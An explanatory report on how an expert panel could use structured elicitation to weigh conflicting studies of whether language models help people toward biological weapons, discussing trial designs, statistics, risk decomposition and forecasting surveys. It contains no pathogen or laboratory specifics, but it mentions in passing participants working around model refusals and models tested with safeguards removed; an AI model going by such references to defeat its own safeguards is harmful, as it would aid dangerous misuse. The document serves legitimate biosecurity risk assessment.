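# Structured expert elicitation for conflicting evidence on AI and biological weapons risk

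## The studies that disagree, and why a panel might use formal elicitation

Structured expert elicitation is a family of methods for collecting experts' judgments, usually as probabilities, and combining them by a procedure that the organisers fix in advance. It is used for decisions that cannot wait for conclusive data, including decisions about artificial intelligence and biological weapons. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on much of the published biology literature and answer questions about it in plain language. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to find out whether this makes it easier to build a biological weapon, and their results disagree. An advisory panel may have to tell a government what the experiments show when taken together.

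The disagreement is about *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources, usually the internet alone. A model that recites a dangerous fact gives no uplift if people could have found the same fact in a minute with a search engine. An *uplift study* therefore compares people who have an AI system with people who do not. Researchers call some of these *red-team studies* because the participants play attackers.

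There have been few real biological attacks to check the experiments against. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) counted 36 biological weapon attacks among the 209,706 attacks listed in the Global Terrorism Database for the past 50 years, or about one in 5,800. All of the studies below used volunteers, paid participants or the researchers themselves instead of observing attackers, and their tasks stand in for some part of what an attacker would do.

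### Plans on paper, 2023 to 2025

The two best-known early trials tested models from 2023. Their results are now out of date, though people still cite them as if they described current systems.

Mouton and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, had 12 teams of three people plan an attack on paper, each team in one of four invented scenarios. Each person could work up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Four teams had only the internet, and the other eight had the internet and one of two language models from the summer of 2023, labelled LLM A and LLM B. Judges scored each plan's biology and operations separately, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers then took the geometric mean of the two scores, so that a plan with good logistics but hopeless biology could not do well. Plans averaged 3.30 with a model and 3.52 without, a difference of 0.22 points. The p-value was 0.64, which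 means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in about 64 of every 100 such studies.

This result is weaker than the finding of no uplift that many readers took it to be. The t-value that Mouton and colleagues report implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects compatible with the data) from 1.25 points worse to 0.8 points better. Twelve teams were too few to detect a moderate effect in either direction. Team composition also seems to have mattered more than the AI. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last among all 15 plans, although both had a model. LLM A also refused many of the detailed questions, so for that model the trial measured a product with its safeguards working.

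The study's scores were expert judgments. Eight judges, four from biology and four from security, used a Delphi process, in which experts score privately, discuss their reasons and score again. The discussion lowered the plans' scores by more than 0.50 points on average, over twice the gap between the AI teams and the internet teams. One further team, made up of experienced users of language models, finished late and missed this step. Its plan got the highest score of all, 5.24, from only four judges. If the discussion lowered every other plan's score equally, it didn't affect the comparison between the AI and internet teams, but there is no guarantee that it did. A panel that relies on this study's data is therefore also relying on expert opinion.

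OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to five hours on five written tasks. Graders marked the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people using GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. The experts used a version of the model that did not refuse questions, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals.

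OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers tested five measures on five tasks in two groups, which makes 50 comparisons. With that many tests, a few will look significant by luck, so the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. A result therefore needed a p-value below 0.001 to pass. According to a footnote, the accuracy difference would have been significant if the researchers had tested only total accuracy. Whether the same data show significant uplift thus depends on how many comparisons the researchers make. OpenAI also questioned whether the usual conventions suit this problem, since they guard against false alarms, and in this field a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm.

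By 2025 the models had changed a great deal. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Those with Claude 4 models, and Claude Opus 4 in particular, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, reports that each group had only 8 to 10 people, that Anthropic hired them through two contractors, and that the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

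Anthropic presents its result as an update to RAND's, arguing that the models of mid-2025 are substantially better than those of late 2023. That very likely explains a large part of the difference. But RAND's teams also had to contend with refusals from the model, while Anthropic's participants did not, and this would shift the results in the same direction. The two results alone cannot show how much of the change comes from more capable models and how much from the absence of refusals.

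Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4 also gave conflicting results. The system card, the safety report released with the model, describes a set of 33 questions on weapons knowledge. Matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them would have caused concern. The model beat the experts on 17, slightly fewer than Anthropic's previous models had. Anthropic gave this result little weight because it considered the human grading unreliable. On a virology test, the model scored above the expert average, but so did its predecessor, and Anthropic no longer considered that test informative.

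### Questions on a screen and work at a bench

The virology test is the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions by the non-profit SecureBio about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In its hardest format, a candidate gets credit for a question only by marking every true statement and no false one, so scores are low. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that about three dozen leading experts, each answering a portion of the test, averaged 22%, and that the latest models, working without a human, score between 55% and 61%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) reports that AI systems were mostly below expert level on public multiple-choice biology tests in early 2023 and have since quickly approached perfect scores. A panel can't use a test that every new model passes to judge which model is more dangerous.

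Uplift is the improvement a person gets from using a model, so a model's own score doesn't measure it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested people with and without AI. The study, led by the American firm Scale AI together with SecureBio, recruited 57 novices. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one long task each, either with AI or without it. The tasks came from eight sets of biology problems and were all done on a computer, and the longest allowed up to 13 hours.

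AI access raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The study's headline figure, 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, although the abstract describes it as novices being 4.16 times more accurate. The odds of a right answer (the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong) rose about fourfold. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

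Two details in Zhang and colleagues complicate the picture. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that people were getting less out of the systems than the systems had to offer. And on one task, an advanced design problem in virology, the uplift disappeared: 0.534 with AI, 0.582 without. All the human participants in that task had received the key scientific paper at the outset. The researchers suspect that this turned a search of the literature into an exercise in reading, and took away the part where AI helps most. (They also left a required section of the instructions out of the participants' version by accident, so the exception is not clean evidence for anything.)

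RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) on the last day of 2025, less than two years after its red-team study. Brent and McKelvey question the common assumption that amateurs fail because they lack *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and cannot easily write down. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build an explosive. They also held dialogues with three 2024 models and judged that these gave accurate guidance through a demanding virology procedure. They conclude that such models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. But their evidence about the models is only what the models wrote. No novice followed the guidance in a laboratory, and no comparison group attempted the task with a search engine, so the study bears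 on whether the information is correct and complete but does not measure uplift in the strict sense.

Laboratory trials are the direct way to find out whether AI helps people do biological work, but until 2026 they were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight people and basic procedures, and saw no uplift from AI. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet group, which fits Brent and McKelvey's doubts about how much tacit knowledge matters better than any claim about AI. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*) gave ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory a harmless three-day task. Three of the five with ChatGPT o1 finished it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. The researchers say the pilot was too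 small for statistical conclusions, and they also helped volunteers who got stuck.

The first large trial came from Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological content. Participants worked without guidance in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled the making of a virus, using a harmless stand-in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

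Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks (p = 0.759). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting success to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. Outside forecasters had also overestimated success. The researchers calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

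Unlike the headline result, the more detailed results mildly favor the AI group. In that group, 68.8% of participants grew and maintained cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group (p = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues chose a statistical model that pools all the tasks. Using it, they estimated a 1.42-fold effect on a typical task, with a 95% probability that the effect lies between 0.74 and 2.62. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

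### What the developers have concluded

AI companies have had to classify their models before this disagreement is settled. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the tier of its safety policy with stricter protections, and called the decision precautionary. OpenAI gives similar reasoning in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, where it says it is not acceptable to wait for a biological event before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. A panel would be misreading such a classification if it cited it as a finding that the danger exists, because it means only that the company could not rule the danger out.

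In 2026 the concern has shifted toward users with more expertise. Anthropic's 2025 models were well below the point where they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, according to a company report covered by the American broadcaster WDBO, but for its current models "the evidence is no longer certain". Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview, announced in spring 2026, partly support this. The Hindustan Times reports that biologists with doctorates worked much faster and wrote better protocols with the model than those who had only the internet, but that every protocol contained errors that would have made it fail. *RSP Evaluations*, a second-hand summary of the company's tests, gives average scores in the virology trial of 0.27 for the control group and up to 0.68 with the model. Participants using the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, down from 6.6 with the previous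 model. These trials again assessed written protocols rather than laboratory work. Active Site has scheduled a second laboratory trial for later in 2026. Four new leading models with better biology capabilities came out during the six months the group took to publish its first trial.

### Different questions, different answers

Five of the controlled trials described above, set side by side, differ in nearly everything that could affect the result.

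| Trial | Participants | Models | Safeguards | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of researchers | Two from 2023 | On | Judges' opinion of an attack plan |
| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Off for experts, on for students | Marks for written answers |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude 4 | Off | Marks for an acquisition plan |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several from 2025 | On | Correct answers on a computer |
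| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several from 2025 | Biology filters off | Finished laboratory work |

The last two rows make the most instructive pair, because so much about them matches. Both studies appeared in February 2026. Both recruited novices and compared AI plus the internet with the internet alone. Both offered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and let people switch between them. One reports a fourfold rise in the odds of success and the other no significant difference, and if anything the safeguards point the wrong way to explain it, since the study with the smaller effect was the one with the filters off. (Filters seem to have mattered little for Scale AI's participants, of whom 89.6% gave no sign of having trouble with them.)

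The remaining differences between the studies are the task and the measure of success. Participants in Scale AI's study succeeded by submitting the right answer, while those in Active Site's had to produce the physical result in three linked tasks. According to Active Site's records, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, the task where AI users did visibly better, but often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for the DNA work. AI users first requested supplies sooner than the internet group, but asked for the correct ones about equally often. A novice cannot easily tell a wrong answer from a right one, and a wrong answer can delay lab work by days.

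Real uplift is also harder to detect across a chain of tasks. Suppose AI raised the success rate of only the cell-growing step, from 55.3% to 68.8% as the trial observed, and left the other steps unchanged. If the steps are independent, the completion rate for the whole chain would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. To have the customary 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, a trial would need around 4,000 people in each group. Active Site's trial had fewer than 80 per group. Both studies can therefore be right: mid-2025 models helped novices a good deal in finding correct answers to hard biology questions, but helped them less, perhaps very little, in completing laboratory work.

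The remaining disagreement is about the world, not study design. Brent and McKelvey think that words can convey most of what a beginner needs. Active Site's completion rates suggest that something stops most beginners even when they have the words, but in the same trial cell work was much easier for unaided participants than the designers had expected, although it is supposedly a craft learned from a mentor. The risk also depends on who the attacker is. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) quotes the researcher David Manheim: "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing." Scale AI, Los Alamos and Active Site all recruited beginners, but AI may most help people who already know the field. An expert's view of the overall risk depends on how they weigh these considerations, and no existing trial settles how to weigh them.

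### Why a tally or an average misleads

The obvious shortcut is to count the studies, which gives five to three for no uplift. The RAND, OpenAI and Active Site studies and Anthropic's small laboratory pilot found no significant difference. The fifth, the Los Alamos pilot, could not have found one. The three on the other side are Anthropic's planning trial, its virology trial of Mythos Preview, and Scale AI's study.

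Vote counting has the known defect of treating a failure to detect an effect as evidence that the effect is absent. Suppose AI really does double the odds, and five independent studies each have the 36% chance of detecting this that Active Site reports. Each study will miss the effect 64% of the time, and the probability that at least three of the five miss it is about 75%. Adding more studies of the same size makes the problem worse. With 25 of them, the majority is wrong more than 90% of the time, because each study is more likely to miss the effect than to detect it, and a larger count makes the majority more likely to reflect that.

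Averaging the effects avoids that defect but has others. A meta-analysis, the standard technique for pooling results, assumes that the studies estimate the same quantity or closely related ones. Here one effect is measured in points of judged viability, another in marks out of 10, a third in odds of a correct answer, and a fourth in completed experiments. One can force them onto a common scale, such as odds ratios. Scale AI's odds ratio is 4.16, and Active Site's counts of four in 77 and five in 76 give about 0.78. The usual formula weights each by its statistical precision and returns a pooled value near 3.5. Almost nine-tenths of the weight falls on Scale AI's study, because it is easy to collect many answers to on-screen questions. The formula has no term for how closely a task resembles what people are worried about, and most biosecurity specialists would surely rank the laboratory trial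 higher on that criterion.

An average over model generations would be even stranger, because half of it would describe systems that nobody would now choose to use. The panel wants to know about today's models and next year's, the models with the least public evidence about them.

### What structured elicitation adds

So someone has to extrapolate from models of 2025 to those of late 2026, from a harmless stand-in to the real thing, and from volunteers in a supervised laboratory to a person working in secret. No formula does this. Experts do it whenever they give an opinion on the subject, mostly without showing how. A panel can discuss the studies and draft a sentence that all members can sign, such as "current models may provide meaningful uplift to some actors". But one member may have a 20% improvement in mind and another a fivefold one, without either learning that they disagree.

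In *structured expert elicitation*, organisers ask experts for numerical estimates. They write down in advance what they will ask, which experts they will ask, what form the answers must take and how they will combine them, so that an outsider can check each step. A *target question* is one whose answer the panel needs and nobody yet knows. A *calibration question*, or seed question, comes from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answer or soon will. They use the experts' answers to calibration questions to judge how far to trust each expert's stated confidence.

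One target question might be what percentage of the AI group would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the Active Site trial with the same tasks and similar novices, but with the best models on sale in October 2026. A single best guess would not show how sure the expert is, so the organisers ask for *percentiles*. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below the 5th percentile, and is equally likely to fall above or below the 50th, the median. An expert who answers 3%, 10% and 30% for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles sees a 5% chance of a result under 3% and a 5% chance of one over 30%. The range from 3% to 30% is this expert's 90% *credible interval*, which the expert believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. If a colleague answers 5%, 25% and 60%, the two can see how far they disagree and ask each other why.

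The organisers could use the same trial for a calibration question, provided the experts have not read it. They could ask what percentage of the internet-only group succeeded in growing cells. The answer is 55.3%, so an expert whose 90% interval ran from 10% to 40% would have missed. One miss means little, since even a perfectly calibrated expert should miss one time in ten. But over 20 such questions, about 18 of the answers should fall inside the expert's intervals, and an expert who captures only eight is far too confident.

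Elicitation creates no new data. If every panel member has learned how AI affects beginners in a laboratory from the same nine successful participants, the panel's combined probability also depends on those nine people, however many experts contribute and however carefully the organisers combine their estimates. Elicitation can record how much people who know the existing evidence well think it supports, and where they disagree. Finding out whether a novice with a 2026 model gets further than a novice without one still requires a trial.

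## Turning the disagreement into questions experts can answer

A government wants to know roughly whether AI raises biological risk, but no expert can put a usable probability on that question. Two experts could both say 90%, one thinking of a chatbot that speeds up the paperwork of a state weapons programme and the other of a beginner who starts a pandemic, and no later event would prove either wrong. Before the panel collects numbers, it has to rewrite the question so that everyone is estimating the same thing and someone could, at least in principle, look up the answer.

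### From a topic to a question

The rewriting can start by specifying the attacker. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) sorts possible attackers into five kinds, from a handful of people with at most an undergraduate degree to world-class teams with budgets of up to $10 billion. An AI system that helps a beginner complete a first experiment may not help a world-class team at all. So the question becomes "Does AI help people with no laboratory training to carry out a biological attack?"

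"AI" is still too vague, because it covers old and new models, with and without safeguards. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) treat the way a company releases a model as a separate multiplier on the harm. Public access through the company's own interface counts as 1, restricted access counts as less, and freely downloadable models can count as more because users can copy them and remove the safeguards. An expert who assumes the model will refuse harmful requests will give a lower number than one who assumes it won't, so the question has to specify both the models and their safeguards: "Do the best models on public sale in October 2026, with their biology filters off, help people with no laboratory training to carry out a biological attack?"

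The organisers then have to name a stand-in for the attack, such as the three core tasks of the Active Site trial, and a baseline for measuring "help". *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes an early exercise in which three small groups of students without scientific training used language models to plan an attack, with no internet-only group for comparison. The same paper points out that everyone with a model in RAND's later study also had the internet, so that study could not show the effect of a model alone. Most attackers would have both, so the usual baseline for uplift, the internet alone, is suitable here too.

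Adding a date and a measurable result turns this into a stricter version of the earlier target question about repeating Active Site's trial: "Suppose a trial copies Active Site's design, recruits similar novices and reports by the end of 2027. What percentage of participants with the internet and the best models on public sale in October 2026, with biology filters off, will complete all three core tasks within eight weeks? What percentage will do so with the internet alone?" Experts can answer both questions in percentiles or in the IDEA protocol's four-step format. The organisers should also say what happens if nobody runs the trial. The usual choice is to drop the question without scoring anyone.

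Questions about harm itself need the same treatment. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked for the probability that an epidemic of human origin would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. Righetti's event is a deliberate release by at most five people, acting without a state or organisation behind them, with more than 10,000 deaths within three years. Percentages for the two events are not comparable, although readers often put them side by side.

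Whether humans caused a biological event is also hard to establish. *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* is a public forecasting question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative that runs to the start of 2030. The organisers accept that the forensic findings may never be conclusive, so they will decide by whether reputable sources consider a human cause highly likely. They also exclude any new finding about the origins of COVID-19. Without that rule, forecasts could have depended on the existing dispute about how that pandemic began.

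### Splitting the risk into stages

Experts can answer the trial question, but it concerns a stand-in task, and the government asked about attacks. *Decomposition* connects the two. The organisers split the path to harm into stages, ask for a probability at each stage, and multiply the probabilities. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also maps the path, but to find points where governments could intervene. Decomposition is useful to a panel because each study bears on only some of the stages.

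The numbers in this table are invented, and they describe a person who has already decided to try.

| Invented case | Planning | Laboratory work | Delivery | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.003 |
| AI doubles planning success | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| AI raises laboratory success | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.015 |

In the second row, AI has a large effect on planning and none in the laboratory, and the overall risk doubles. A planning trial would show strong uplift and a laboratory trial would show none, and both results would be correct. The results of Anthropic's planning trial and Active Site's laboratory trial could be consistent for this reason. But Anthropic's figure, a 2.53-fold improvement according to the forum essay *how to solve ai biosecurity*, compares marks for written plans. Experts could reasonably be asked to judge how much more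 likely a plan with two and a half times the marks is to work.

A null result is also compatible with a wider range of overall probabilities than the second row shows. If the effect on the laboratory stage lies within Active Site's confidence interval (0.24 to 2.62 times), and AI also doubles planning success, the overall probability could be from 0.0014 to 0.016, or about half to five times the internet-only figure. None of the trials measured delivery or how many people would try, so the panel has only historical cases and judgment for those estimates.

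### When the stages depend on each other

Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if each one is conditional on success at the stages before it. In symbols, the probability of getting through all three is

P(plan) × P(laboratory | plan) × P(delivery | plan and laboratory),

where the bar means "given". As Anterola and colleagues note, this is just the chain rule of probability and doesn't require the stages to be independent. Trouble starts when experts estimate each stage for an average person and the organisers multiply those averages, because people who succeed at one hard thing tend to be better than average at the next.

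The size of the error can be surprising. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that one would-be attacker in ten is skilled. The skilled ones succeed at planning, laboratory work and delivery with probabilities of 0.75, 0.41 and 0.65, and everyone else with probabilities of 0.25, 0.01 and 0.15. The averages over the whole group are still 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20, exactly as in the table. But the chance that a randomly chosen member gets all the way through is

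0.1 × (0.75 × 0.41 × 0.65) + 0.9 × (0.25 × 0.01 × 0.15) ≈ 0.020,

nearly seven times the 0.003 that comes from multiplying the averages.

The same mistake can exaggerate the effect of AI. Suppose AI raises laboratory success to 0.25 across the group by helping only the unskilled, whose chance goes from 0.01 to about 0.23. According to the table, overall risk would rise fivefold, but in the mixed group it rises from 0.020 to 0.028, a little over a third, because most of the extra people who get through the laboratory then fail at delivery. If AI also helped them with delivery, the rise would be much larger. So the organisers should ask "Of the people who have succeeded in the laboratory with AI, what percentage would succeed at the next stage?" and say whether those people still have the AI.

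Righetti ran into this problem when experts and forecasters commented on a draft. He had based his estimate of success outside the laboratory, about 20%, on the general population of novices. The commenters pointed out that anyone who had already managed the laboratory work would be unusually capable. He raised the figure by judgment and did not model the correlation. The size of the increase is unclear because his text gives 50% and his table gives 26% for the same parameter.

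### Conditional questions

Experts can also estimate the overall risk directly, under different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. This means asking *conditional questions* of the form "If X happens, what is the probability of Y?" The Forecasting Research Institute built its 2025 survey around such questions. It recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, of whom 78% had doctorates and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. It also recruited 22 *superforecasters*, generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the risk of the 100,000-death epidemic in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios. In each scenario, AI had reached a certain level in a test in the first quarter of 2026.

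The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and some of the other capabilities produced similar increases. The superforecasters gave similar answers. The experts' median was 1.25% for a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed protection against *jailbreaks* (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Based on those medians, the safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the original 0.3%.

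Most of the experts expected the capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040. Within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 already matched the top virologists on the test. The institute thinks AI had probably also passed another of its thresholds, for long written answers about biological threats.

The 1.5% estimate was for a scenario that the experts seem to have thought unlikely, which is one reason to be cautious about concluding that the risk is now 1.5% or that AI has multiplied it by five. An expert's overall estimate has to be an average of the risk if the condition is met and the risk if it isn't, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each case is. If the overall estimate is 0.3% and the estimate with the condition met is 1.5%, the expert can give the condition at most a 20% chance. (This check is rough, because the medians can come from different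 people.) An expert who imagines AI beating virologists years earlier than expected will probably also imagine faster progress in everything else, including tools that the test does not cover. The 1.5% includes the effects of all that progress, so the effect of the virology skill alone might be much smaller.

A later survey suggests that the jump never happened. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts for 2028 from 77 people, again a mix of superforecasters and specialists. o3 had met the virology condition by the time of the survey. The median forecast was still 0.3%, the same as the earlier experts' figure before AI met the condition, even though the new definition of the event was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The comparison is loose because the groups had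 different members and some people may not have known about the o3 result. Still, experts seem to start doubting a test they had considered an important warning once a model passes it.

Parry and colleagues also surveyed the experts again after Active Site's trial found no significant uplift, and 65 of the 77 responded. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For a hypothetical 2026 repeat in which 25% of AI users and 5% of the internet group succeeded, their median was 0.7%, so a fivefold effect in the laboratory roughly doubled the estimated risk. The increase can be smaller than fivefold because the survey counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and beginners with chatbots account for only part of the total. If they accounted for a third of the 0.3% and the rest stayed the same, multiplying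 their share by five would raise the total to 0.7%. To find out whether its experts reason this way, a panel should ask them what share of the risk comes from beginners with chatbots.

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for choosing which conditions to ask about. Their paper, *Conditional Trees*, covers a different subject, the risk that AI causes human extinction. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions with checkable outcomes. They then ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to shift their estimate of that risk. An event that would shift the estimate a lot but almost certainly won't happen scores low. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as popular questions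 on forecasting websites, though only eight people supplied the ratings.

The method suits the dispute about tacit knowledge because Brent and McKelvey and their critics could each say what completion rate among unaided beginners would change their minds. It is slow, however, and McCaslin and colleagues write that their forecasters' task was unusually difficult, partly because it involved low probabilities and conditional judgments.

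### From test results to a risk estimate

Righetti's report is the most complete attempt to take a trial result and work out what it implies for the risk of an epidemic. His model multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people with a given education and enough money;
- the share who could make a virus in a laboratory;
- the share of those who would get past the obstacles outside it;
- the share who would try in a given year;
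- the probability that a release grows into an epidemic;
- the deaths if it does.

He draws the inputs from past attacks, comparisons with other kinds of violence, interviews and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

His rounded central values illustrate the calculation. For biologists with laboratory doctorates, he assumes 150,000 people, a 20% chance of success in the laboratory and a 65% chance of success outside it. He also assumes that 0.3 in a million of them would try each year and that a release has a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic. Multiplying these gives a risk of about 0.12% a year. For science graduates, he assumes 20 million people, a 1% chance of success in the laboratory, a 26% chance outside it, 0.03 in a million trying each year and the same 20% chance of an epidemic, which gives about 0.03% a year. Everyone else adds very little, so the total is about 0.15% a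 year. In this model, three-quarters of the present risk comes from a small group of specialists, whom the trials with novices do not cover.

Righetti then defines the dangerous level of AI by what a trial would find. One threshold is that AI lets an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates make a virus in the laboratory within three months. Another is that AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges scores at 7 out of 9 on average, on the scale from RAND's red-team study, where plans made with AI averaged 3.30. He estimates that if a system crossed both thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the annual risk would rise from 0.15% (90% credible interval 0.02% to 1.4%) to 1.0% (0.15% to 13%), and expected deaths per year from about 2,000 to 14,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.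 Their agreement is only partly reassuring, because they were reviewing his analysis when they gave their estimates.

A null trial can be more informative when the threshold is set in percentage points. The Active Site result didn't rule out that AI doubled the success rate, but success was rare in both groups. A standard calculation from the trial's counts puts the difference between roughly 10 points in favor of the internet group and 7 points in favor of the AI group, so a 10-point gain from AI is outside the range for those tasks and models. The trial was shorter than the one Righetti describes and used a harmless stand-in, so it doesn't settle whether mid-2025 models were below his threshold, but it is evidence that they hadn't crossed it.

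The model also helps readers find assumptions that no trial could support. In Righetti's summary table, AI doubles the share of graduates and of less educated people who would try, but does not change success outside the laboratory. Without that doubling, the multiplication gives about 0.7% instead of roughly 1%, so nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about motivation. An expert who disagrees with the guess can change that one number, which is much more useful than disagreeing with the total.

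Anterola and colleagues used a similar model and concluded that the public evidence on biological risk is too thin to support any numerical threshold. Righetti's own interval supports nearly the same conclusion, since the upper end of the AI estimate is about 85 times the lower end.

Technologies other than AI could also make the laboratory stage easier. In *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion*, a RAND report, Del Castello and Willis (2025) had experts judge how mature eight biotechnologies are now and will be in the near term. They used the answers to assess how far each technology lowers the barriers for attackers without state backing. The method is meant to be repeatable, so that analysts can track which technologies are moving fastest. Because a maturity rating is not a probability, a panel would still have to judge how much a tool becoming routine changes the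 laboratory success rate. But the ratings would help experts separate AI's effect from that of other technologies. If kits and automation make the work easier for everybody by 2028, the internet-only group improves too, and experts who forget this will credit AI with the whole change. Del Castello and Willis recommend drawing on a broader variety of experts in future rounds.

### Wording that gives too much away

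Precise questions in this field can help attackers. A list of stages with their probabilities can show an attacker where people usually fail. A conditional question such as "If a model could do this step, how much would the risk rise?" can show them what to ask a model for. Righetti leaves out which viruses might cause an epidemic and how someone might release one, on the grounds that even speculation could be hazardous. As a result, outsiders cannot check his estimate of a 20% chance that a release becomes an epidemic, one of his most influential inputs, as closely as they can check the number of science graduates.

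A panel can reduce the problem by asking about harmless stand-in tasks and about outcomes ("completes the core tasks") instead of methods. It can also publish only broad stages and keep the finer breakdown for members with clearance. If the wording is too vague, though, two experts may assume different pathogens and give estimates that shouldn't be combined. The organisers then need a definition that they share with all the experts but not with the public. Secret evidence is a related difficulty. In the survey that Righetti used, some of the experts with much higher estimates for one obstacle cited private red-team studies, which the other participants may not have seen.

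### Probabilities too small to check

Hardly anyone has a feel for the difference between 0.03% and 0.3%, though most people have some feel for the difference between 30% and 60%. Righetti notes that without long records it is hard to tell an event that happens once in 100 years from one that happens once in 1,000 or 10,000. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

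Experts cannot correct such estimates from experience in time to be useful. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore be only weak evidence for the lower figure, and it would take nearly 250 such years for the evidence to favor it by 20 to 1.

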